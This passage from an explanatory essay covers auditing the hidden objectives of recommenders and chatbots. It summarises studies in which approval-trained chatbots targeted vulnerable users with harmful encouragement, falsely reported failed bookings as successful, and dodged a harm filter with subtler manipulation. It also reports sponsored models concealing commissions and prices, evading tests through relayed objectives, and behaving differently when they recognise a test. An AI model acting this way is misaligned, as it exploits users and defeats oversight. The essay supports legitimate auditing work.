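If the marketplace wants as many checks as possible, it can get her to check at most a third of orders (0.25 ÷ 0.75). If she gave warnings their full weight, it could get her to check about 42% (0.25 ÷ 0.60). Her scepticism therefore limits the marketplace's influence but does not fully protect her.

Another objection is that true information cannot harm a rational person, because she can always ignore it. This holds for the judge. If she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted all 100 defendants, she would be right about the 70 who are innocent. If she follows his results, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, which also makes 70. She is no worse off than with no investigation, yet the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would from a perfectly accurate one.

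But this holds only if she knows how the investigation works. Suppose the prosecutor secretly switches to a test that returns "guilty" for everyone, while she believes he is still using the old one. She would convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30. She would have been better off ignoring him, even though he reported every result truthfully.

In a collective decision, private messages can do harm even when everyone knows what the sender wants. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) models a challenger whose policy is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Only he knows it. The current policy is at 0, left voters prefer −0.2, right voters prefer 0.4, and he needs votes from both groups to win. If everyone sees the same ads, he always loses, because any shared belief about his policy that attracts one group repels the other.

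With private ads he can tell left voters that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough to win over the group that hears it. Whenever his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time, both statements are true and he wins. In those cases his policy averages −0.1, so the right voters who helped elect him get, on average, a policy that is worse for them than the current one.

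Titova assumes that each voter backs whichever option looks better to them. A right voter who instead considered what left voters must have heard for the challenger to win would become more suspicious. The result also requires that only the challenger advertises privately and that his claims can be verified, because empty promises would not persuade both sides. Still, it shows that true messages can leave rational people worse off as a group.

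In the town, the Red voters lose because of reminders they never received. They had no message to read sceptically or ignore.

### A chatbot that behaved well with almost everyone

So far the operator has chosen who gets what, but a trained model can also develop a selective pattern that nobody asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn their users' approval, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

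In one setting, simulated users brought the chatbot problems they might take to a therapist, such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses. Most gave high ratings to sound advice. A minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful behaviour, and their profiles hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

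The chatbot could also use hints unrelated to gullibility. When the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to use colour faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another version, both kinds of users began with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It made more mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

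The chatbot's configured objective was approval, and pursuing it led the chatbot to target vulnerable people, though nobody had told it to look for them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues argue that the behavior matters as long as a small share of real users reward harmful replies, which seems plausible.

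In this case many of the harmful messages would look harmful to anyone who read them. One reply praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for gambling. The difficulty is finding such replies. If a reviewer reads random conversations from the therapy setting, and 2% of them are harmful, the chance of missing every harmful one is

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

where n is the number of conversations. With 50 conversations the chance is 36%, and the reviewer needs about 150 to bring it below 5%. If only one conversation in a hundred on the whole service is of this kind, the number rises to about 15,000. The sum also assumes that the chatbot behaves badly with every gameable user and that the reviewer recognises it.

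Harmful messages can also be hard to recognize. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that kept returning errors, which users could not see, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers added a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather, which sounds considerate when read alone.

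Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that only the party that trains the model can check its replies to the kinds of inputs used in training.

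A reviewer who samples messages at random will eventually find the chatbot's harmful replies by reading more conversations, but 100 random texts from the town will include about 50 reminders whichever operator sent them. Keeping some information about the recipient with each message helps in both cases. In a sample of 1,000 therapy conversations, 20 harmful replies look like an error rate of 2%. Sorting the conversations by user profile might show that only 20 were with gullible users and that all 20 of those contained a harmful reply. The reviewer still has to guess which trait to sort by, and few reviewers would think to try one like favourite colour.

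### When the text gives the aim away

Messages are evidence of an aim to the extent that an operator without that aim would have been less likely to send them. This can be put as a ratio:

probability of this archive if the operator favours Blue ÷ probability of this archive if it is neutral

If both operators in the town are certain to send 500 reminders and 500 library notices, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading the messages should not change how suspicious a reviewer is. Reading them is worthwhile when the ratio is far from 1.

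A false message can greatly raise the probability that its operator has a hidden objective. Few neutral operators would give Red voters the wrong election date, and fewer still would do it 500 times. A message's wording can also reveal its intended audience. If all 500 reminders gave addresses of polling stations in Blue neighbourhoods, an auditor could detect the skew from the message archive without a list of recipients.

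Some aims require the operator to name what it is promoting. A supermarket can hardly fill a cashier's job without saying which supermarket is hiring, and a chatbot's sales pitch must mention the product at some point. An operator can also reveal part of its aim by how many messages it sends on each subject. One that sends 950 messages about crime and 50 about schools shows which subject it wants voters to think about, though perhaps not which candidate it supports.

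Aims that require telling different groups different things are also easier to detect from the texts. In Titova's model, the challenger can win only if left and right voters do not see each other's ads, and Titova recommends publishing all of them. Anyone who compared his two statements could see that his policy must lie between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters would then reject him. An archive containing only the ad texts would be enough to defeat him, but it would not expose the operator who sent every reminder to Blue.

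## Chatbots that steer users toward a sponsor

Titova's remedy, publishing every ad, is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes a new reply for each person. The operator can also pursue its aim through what the chatbot emphasises, puts first or omits within a reply.

Suppose Dana asks a shopping assistant to compare two kettles. One costs $60, boils in two minutes and has a one-year guarantee. The other costs $35, boils in three minutes and has a three-year guarantee. If the maker of the $60 kettle is a sponsor, the assistant can mention speed first, give that kettle four sentences and the other one sentence, and leave out the guarantees. Every sentence would be true. If Dana's neighbour asks about toasters, and the sponsor's toaster is slow but has a long guarantee, the assistant can praise the guarantee and leave out speed. The two replies would have no claim in common, but both would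 favour the sponsor.

In 2026, several researchers gave chatbots a sponsor or a hidden preference and measured how closely the advice followed it. They wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show what an operator could do with current models, but not how many do.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

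Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. In the other four, participants talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The first chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants about the promotion and put a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

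| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot produced a rise of only 4.4 points, which could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ significantly.

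The detection score is based on whether participants reported noticing any bias and, if they did, which books they thought the shop was promoting. Those who noticed no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% noticed bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a score of 0.223 × 0.801, or about 17.9%. Most participants therefore noticed no bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

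Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, and the versions did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since people did not give up the promoted books more readily. This is fairly weak evidence, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, a loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

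In the transcripts, the persuading chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. It was also 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats and warnings to unsponsored books. It rarely made up claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, this does not prove that the hedging caused the choices. Still, a reviewer who checked only whether the praise for sponsored books was accurate would have missed the tactics most closely linked to success.

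The covert chatbot used every persuasion tactic less. It described the unsponsored books almost as fully as the sponsored ones and personalised its pitch about half as much. It persuaded fewer people, but participants still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance, and fewer than 15% of them noticed any bias.

### What the labels changed

The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Based on the study's standard errors, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to a very small increase. The two groups also took part in separate rounds a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

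The chatbot's arguments were much the same with or without labels, although it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. A label on the $60 kettle would show Dana who had paid, but not that the cheaper kettle had a longer guarantee.

It is also possible that many participants saw the label and did not mind. A sponsored book cost them nothing extra and may have suited them as well as any other. A label might have more effect on someone about to overpay.

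### A flight at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed the cost to the user much more clearly. The researchers told 23 models to act as a travel company's booking assistant, and encouraged but did not require them to favour a few airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

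Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Users whose messages suggested they were well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poorer.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they concealed the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about details such as cost, duration or stopovers, so fact-checking would not have caught these omissions.

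The researchers also changed the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, to tell the model to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. An auditor who read that prompt without testing the system would have concluded that the system acted in the customer's interest.

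To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) ÷ w + γ × r × cₛ

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. A high α means the model leans toward the sponsor regardless of these values. A high β means it gives more weight to how much the extra cost would hurt the user, and a high γ means it gives more weight to how much the company would earn. Most models had a moderate to high α and were sensitive to the user's wealth, while the commission affected them less consistently.

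*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had been in the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier users, in 71% of trials when the user had $5,000 and about 90% when the user had $200,000. These figures barely changed when the commission rose from 1% to 20%, so the operator's request was enough to make the model favour the sponsor even when the operator stood to earn little.

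Maier and colleagues also found that the measurements depend heavily on how researchers classify the replies. Like Wu and colleagues, they used another language model as a judge. When three different judge models classified the same 1,000 replies, the rates of sponsored recommendations were 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early run, the judge's input included the chatbots' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. The judge counted these mentions as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealment was only 3%. With the reasoning removed, the final concealment rate for the ten open-weight models was 72%.

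### Swapping the hidden target

A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's product may be steering the user, or the product may be the better choice. The researchers in the book and flight experiments could separate these explanations because they picked the sponsors at random. A mirrored-target test separates them more systematically by asking the same question twice and changing only which option the hidden instruction favours.

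Suppose two language courses cost the same, but one has more live lessons and the other has more practice exercises, and the user says that both matter equally. The tester asks the chatbot which course to choose, with a hidden instruction to favour the one with more live lessons, then asks again with a hidden instruction to favour the other. The chatbot is steering the user if its recommendation switches with the instruction, whereas recommending the same course both times means the instruction has not changed its advice.

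The result can be expressed as a net alignment score:

S = (replies recommending the target − replies recommending the other option) ÷ all replies

A chatbot that always follows the hidden target scores 1, and one that always recommends the opposite scores −1. One that always prefers live lessons scores 0, because live lessons are the target in exactly half of the trials. A chatbot that never makes a choice also scores 0, so the score should be reported with the underlying counts.

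Li (2026), in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 25 invented choices. Each choice had two mirrored targets and two set-ups, and Li ran every combination five times, for a total of 500 replies. In one set-up, the model that answered the user received the hidden objective, which explicitly allowed deception and pressure. In the other, separate model calls rewrote the objective and passed it on, so the answering model received a preference for one option but not the original instruction.

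| What the answering model saw | Recommended the target | Recommended the other option | Made no choice | Net alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original objective | 37 | 76 | 137 | −0.156 |
| A relayed preference | 65 | 16 | 169 | 0.196 |

The model's advice leaned against the target on average when it was given the objective directly, but leaned toward the target in a system built from the same model where other calls relayed the objective. A safety tester who tried only the direct version might have concluded that the model resists this kind of manipulation.

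The relayed version recommended the target in only 26% of replies. About two-thirds of the change in the score came from fewer recommendations of the other option. Li suggests that the model may have recognised and distrusted the manipulative instruction when given it directly, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The set-ups also differed in their prompts, the number of model calls and the information passed between them, so something other than rewriting the objective may have changed the advice.

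Li lists other limits. The test used one model and made-up products, and no real person received the advice. The people or models that classified the replies may have known which option was the target. Li finalized the design before collecting these replies but did not register it publicly.

Checking each message for deception may not be enough. In one recorded case, the step that rewrote instructions for the answering model had, by its own report, removed a plan to play down a course's weakness, but it kept the aim of recommending that course. The answering model never received the original objective, so it could not have disclosed it even if the user had asked. An auditor would therefore need logs of the relayed instructions.

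A full mirrored-target test requires control over the hidden instruction, so usually only the operator or an auditor working with it can run one. An outsider can try a rougher version by swapping the brand names in a question and leaving the products' features in place. If the chatbot still recommends the same brand after the swap, it favours that brand, although the cause could be the brand's reputation in the training data rather than a sponsor.

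### What OpenAI promises about answers

OpenAI's advertising in ChatGPT differs from these experiments. OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer. At launch, it showed ads only to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. The launch rules kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and let Free users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI has since expanded advertising to 89 countries.

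OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT's ad system chooses ads for each user based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. To find possible matches, the system turns the conversation into search queries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). In most campaigns, advertisers either pay per click or have the system optimise for an outcome, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Delivery skew is therefore as possible here as on any other advertising platform.

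OpenAI's promise of independence covers the answer above the ad, and the company says it optimises that answer to be most helpful to the user. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT's own answers will not contain the kind of steering that Wu and colleagues tested. But the promise does not cover every chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. A travel site that builds its booking assistant on GPT-5.1 writes the assistant's instructions itself, and the flight experiment imitated this situation. The Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing are another case, because the business behind each agent has an obvious interest in what it recommends. Users reach these agents by clicking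 an ad, so they should know a sponsor is involved, but most people in the book experiment still chose a sponsored book after a warning.

Google also sells ads next to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Maier and colleagues note that these ads reached desktop computers in May 2025 and eleven more countries by that December.

Outsiders can study the ads because they are labeled. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) uses a large-scale analysis to examine who sees them. The promise about answers is harder to check because an answer influenced by a sponsor would carry no label. A researcher could compare many answers about a company from before and after it began to advertise, but would have to rule out the effects of other changes to the model. Running ads on separate systems keeps the ad auction from affecting answers,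 but would not by itself rule out a preference trained into the model. None of these studies gives evidence that ChatGPT has such a preference.

### Can users protect themselves?

Maier and colleagues tested whether users could prevent the steering by adding a short request to their message. They tried four versions of the request in the flight experiment, none longer than about thirty tokens (words or parts of words).

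| Added request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

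The user's request for a table worked on all twelve models, and the result hardly depended on which judge classified the replies. It lowered GPT-4o's rate to zero, while an operator's system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer lowered it from 45% to 26%.

This comparison favors the user's request, though, because the request said to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, while the system prompt asked for the customer's interest in general. When two flights have similar schedules and one is half the price, that rule determines the answer. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well on the open-weight models, and Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule. The title of their paper may therefore overstate the table's effect.

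Most purchases are more complicated. If Dana asks for a neutral table of kettles, the chatbot still chooses the columns, and it could include boiling times but leave out guarantees. It also can't list kettles outside its candidate pool. In the flight experiment, both options were already in the prompt, so the model could not hide the cheaper one by failing to retrieve it.

People also have to think to ask for a comparison. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who used the persuading chatbot noticed any bias, so a safeguard that depends on suspicion would have helped few of them. A habit of always asking would avoid this problem, and Maier and colleagues recommend that schools teach it.

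An operator could also change its instructions to counter these requests. The sponsorship instruction in these tests was mild, and the researchers did not let the operator adjust it once users began asking for tables. A firmer instruction might be harder for users to override, particularly since developers have worked on training models to put the operator's instructions above the user's. Asking the model to ignore sponsorship instructions could also fail in a system like the one Li tested, where the answering model may have no indication that its preference came from a sponsor. Li did not test such requests.

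Maier and colleagues found a more serious problem when a user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 replies, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also count. They estimated from 30 replies that this inflated the figure by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to exclude an error of nearly 10%. Even if the error were that large, most replies would still have promoted the loans.

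The researchers did not try the counter-prompts on this user, and they doubt that a comparison would help someone in that position. If the user asked for a table, the chatbot could compare several payday lenders accurately and still leave out cheaper ways to borrow.

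## What observed choices reveal about an objective

A chatbot that keeps leaving out cheaper ways to borrow may be serving lenders who pay its operator. It may also have learned from web pages where payday lenders advertise heavily, or it may favour answers that users tend to click on. Someone who sees only the answers has to infer the system's objective from its choices.

### The inverse problem

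Engineers normally start with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. They then train a system to find a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy, or a record of choices, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists do something similar when they infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions under which a given policy would be optimal. They found that there are usually a great many, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested taking a reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse policies. This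 excludes the zero reward, but the chosen function may not be the operator's actual objective, because an operator has no reason to pick weights that make its system's choices look as clear-cut as possible.

A reward function is partially identifiable if the data narrow down the possibilities without singling one out, however much data there is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of such data can separate R₁ from R₂. They group together all the reward functions that produce the same data and call the result the invariance partition.

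Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the auditor's question. Let g(R) be the answer to that question if R is the true reward function. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, every reward function that fits the data has to give the same answer.

Suppose one lender's chatbot earns 10 points for each loan a user signs. Another lender's chatbot earns 4 of those points early, when the user asks about monthly payments, and loses them if the user leaves without signing. Both earn a total of 10 points for a conversation that ends in a loan and nothing otherwise. If training finds the best policy for each, the two chatbots will behave identically, so an auditor cannot tell from their conversations which reward the operator used. Skalse and colleagues list this kind of change, called potential shaping, among those that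 optimal behaviour does not reveal. But an auditor who only needs to know whether the chatbot is trying to sell loans does not have to distinguish the two rewards, because both favour selling loans.

### Two probes and a ratio

The feed with one free slot shows how far a few choices can narrow down an objective. Message 1 has a 0.10 chance of a click and a 0.01 chance of a share, and message 2 has chances of 0.06 and 0.03. Suppose an auditor knows these predictions and knows that the system adds up the weighted chances, but does not know the click weight a or the share weight b. If the system shows message 2, then

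0.06a + 0.03b > 0.10a + 0.01b, so b > 2a

The auditor now pairs message 1 with a third message, which has a 0.05 chance of a click and a 0.02 chance of a share. If the system shows message 1, then

0.10a + 0.01b > 0.05a + 0.02b, so b < 5a

From two choices, the auditor has learned that a share counts between two and five times as much as a click.

A third probe would halve this range if it compared message 1 with a message that has chances of 0.065 and 0.02, because the two tie when the ratio is 3.5, the midpoint of the range. Ten probes that each halved the range would narrow it to a width of about 0.003. The absolute size of the weights would still be unknown, because weights of 1 and 4 produce the same choices as weights of 10 and 40.

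The range from 2 to 5 may already be enough to tell whether a share counts more than a click, since the answer is the same at every ratio in it. But we can't tell from the range whether message 1 would beat a message with chances of 0.07 and 0.02, because those two tie at a ratio of 3.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied a similar method to a language model. They trained the model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew in advance what objective the method should recover. For each prompt, they paired a reply from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's reply as preferred. From these pairs they estimated a probability distribution over the weights the reward might give to different features of the text. Each new round of pairs should narrow the distribution. If it widens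 instead, the pairs may conflict, or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong.

As a final check, Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward they had inferred, and toxicity fell about as much as it had under the real reward. This is good evidence that the inferred reward leads to similar behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is the original reward, since other reward functions could have passed the same check. They also had the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor may not have.

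### What randomness adds

A feed that always shows the highest-scoring message reveals the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. This happens when the system chooses the lower-scoring option more often the closer the two scores are.

In the standard model of this kind of noise, the logarithm of the odds of showing one message over another is proportional to the difference between their scores. Suppose the system shows message 1 in 40% of its contests with message 2, and in 52.5% of its contests with the third message. The log-odds are about −0.4 and 0.1, so the first difference in scores is −4 times the second:

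0.04a − 0.02b = −4 × (0.05a − 0.01b), so b = 4a

The auditor now gets an exact ratio instead of a range from the same two pairs, but needs far more observations. Distinguishing 52.5% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 trials.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Epsilon-greedy exploration, for example, has the wrong form because it shows every lower-ranked message equally often, no matter how close the message came to first place.

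### Predictions the auditor cannot see

So far the auditor has known the system's predictions, but outsiders rarely do. Two example systems both give a click a weight of 1 and predict the same chances of a click, 0.10 for message 1 and 0.06 for message 2.

| | Share weight | Predicted share, message 1 | Predicted share, message 2 | Score, message 1 | Score, message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
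| System B | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

An auditor who sees only a system's choices cannot separate the operator's weights from the model's predictions. For example, the operator of system A might value a share four times as much as a click. The operator of system B might value them equally but use a model that predicts a share chance four times as high as system A's for every message. The two systems will choose the same message from every pair, because multiplying every predicted share chance by some number and dividing the share weight by the same number leaves every score unchanged.

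The problem also arises outside feeds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe impossibility results that Armstrong and Mindermann published in 2018 for a learner that has to infer both an agent's goals and how the agent turns goals into choices from a single stream of behaviour. A learner that favours simple explanations will always have some unsatisfactory ones to choose from.

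An auditor can assume that the system's predictions are roughly accurate and measure how often people actually click and share. If people share message 2 only 3% of the time, system B's prediction of 12% is badly wrong, and a company that retrains its model often would probably have corrected it. But the auditor measures group averages, while the system predicts for each person. If the auditor's estimates of the chances of sharing could each be wrong by 20%, the same two probes would show only that the ratio lies between about 1.4 and 12.5.

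The auditor also has to know which messages were in the candidate pool. If a filter removed message 1 before the ranking began, message 2's win is not evidence about the weights, and the lower bound of 2 has no basis. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found that this kind of mistake about the available options can have catastrophic consequences for the inferred reward.

Data from different conditions may help with these problems, though more data of the same kind will not. For agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that observing the same reward in sufficiently different environments helps to identify it. So does observing it under two different discount factors, which set how much future rewards count. An auditor might therefore compare a feed in two countries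 where people share at different rates. This comparison requires the operator to use the same weights in both countries, which is not a safe assumption. In 2020, for example, Facebook reduced its boost for civic and health posts in only a few countries.

All of these methods also assume that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if the system can recognise a test, several objectives may fit the auditor's limited evidence.

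### From the settings to the reason for them

Even if the auditor overcomes all of this and establishes that a share counts four times as much as a click, the operator's reason is still unknown. It may want posts to reach people who have not joined yet, or it may have found that users value the posts they share. Franck and Peitz, who drew up the list of sixteen objectives for recommenders, call this the "inferential gap" between design levers and objectives. They discuss it in terms of counterfactuals, incentives and effects, each of which can help narrow it.

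A counterfactual describes what the system would have done if something had been different. Suppose an online shop ranks its own brand of kettle first. An auditor could list the same kettle under an outside seller's name. If it drops to fifth place, the ranking depends on the seller or on something connected with the seller, such as delivery speed, so the auditor should repeat the test with equal delivery times. The mirrored-target test for chatbots uses the same logic.

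The auditor must also decide what else to let change. In a companion paper, Franck and Peitz distinguish counterfactuals that hold the market fixed from those that let sellers respond, for example by changing their prices. They note that this choice can reverse the conclusion about whether a ranking helps or harms users.

An example with their scoring rule, s = v − αp, shows how. Suppose one kettle is worth $50 to Dana and costs $30, while another is worth $30 and costs $15. With α at 1, the shop recommends the first kettle, and Dana gains $20. If the shop raises α to 2, so that price counts double, the scores are −10 and 0, and it recommends the second kettle. At these prices, Dana gains only $15, which is $5 less than before. But the first seller can win back the top place by cutting its price to $24, which raises its score to 2. If the other price stays the same, Dana then gains $26, which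 is $6 more than before the shop raised α.

Incentives narrow the list of plausible objectives, because an operator is unlikely to pursue one from which it gains nothing. But an operator's incentives can conflict. In Drugov and Jeon's model, a streaming service gains bargaining power by favouring its own shows. It also has a reason to favour whichever show seems better in advance, because this raises the value subscribers can expect. Depending on which incentive is stronger, the service may favour its own shows or those of outside studios. An auditor who found a tilt toward outside studios therefore could not conclude that the recommendations were unbiased.

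Effects show who benefits, but alone they are poor evidence of an objective, as with the state agency whose Google ads reached more men than it wanted. They are more informative when combined with the other two kinds of evidence. If the shop's kettle drops when only the seller's name changes, the shop earns more from its own brand, and its sales rise as a result, then the shop is probably favouring its own brand to make money. Any one of these facts would leave several other explanations open.

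### Three claims of different strength

An auditor can make three kinds of claim about a system, and each requires different evidence. The table shows an example of each for the town where an operator sent election reminders only to Blue voters.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system has effect E | The texts increased the Blue vote | A comparison with turnout under a different way of sending the texts, ideally from a randomised experiment |
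| The system behaves as if maximising O | It sends reminders where they add the most Blue votes | Choices in cases where O and its rivals would lead to different results, with a known candidate pool and known predictions |
| The operator intended O | The operator wanted Blue to win | Instructions, internal messages or rejected alternatives that show what people knew and why they acted |

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that an auditor making a claim about effects must specify the change to the system, the outcome of interest and the measure used to quantify it. "The texts helped Blue" specifies none of these. A better claim is that sending the reminders only to Blue voters, instead of splitting them evenly between the parties, raised Blue's expected margin by ten votes.

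Sharma and colleagues also distinguish three types of measure. An associational measure describes the system as it is, such as the share of reminders that went to Blue voters, and requires only records. An interventional measure describes what would happen if something changed, such as how many people would vote if the operator sent the reminders at random. A counterfactual measure describes what would have happened in a particular past case, such as whether a Red voter who stayed at home would have voted if she had received a reminder. Sharma and colleagues note that counterfactual measures are hard, and perhaps impossible, to obtain in practice. For most audits of effects, an interventional measure is the realistic goal.

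Before claiming that the system behaves as if maximising O, the auditor has to rule out other objectives that fit the same choices. In the town, total turnout is one such objective, so the auditor needs a group for whom it conflicts with maximising Blue votes. Suppose a reminder raises turnout by 3 points among young Red voters and by 2 points among Blue voters. An operator that maximises turnout would send reminders to the young Red voters first, while one that maximises Blue votes would send them none. If the young Red voters get only library notices, total turnout is no longer a plausible objective, provided the system had also predicted the larger effect on them.

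The words "as if" limit the claim to a pattern in the choices. That pattern could come from a weight that an engineer entered, from labels in the training data, or from a list of phone numbers that happened to contain only Blue voters, so it doesn't establish what anyone wanted.

Establishing intent requires evidence of what people knew and why they made their decisions, such as Facebook's internal memos. But evidence of intent cannot replace evidence of an effect. The clients of the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed had political aims, yet none of the posts went viral, and even a full set of the clients' instructions would not show that anyone changed their mind.

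### Is it enough to regulate effects?

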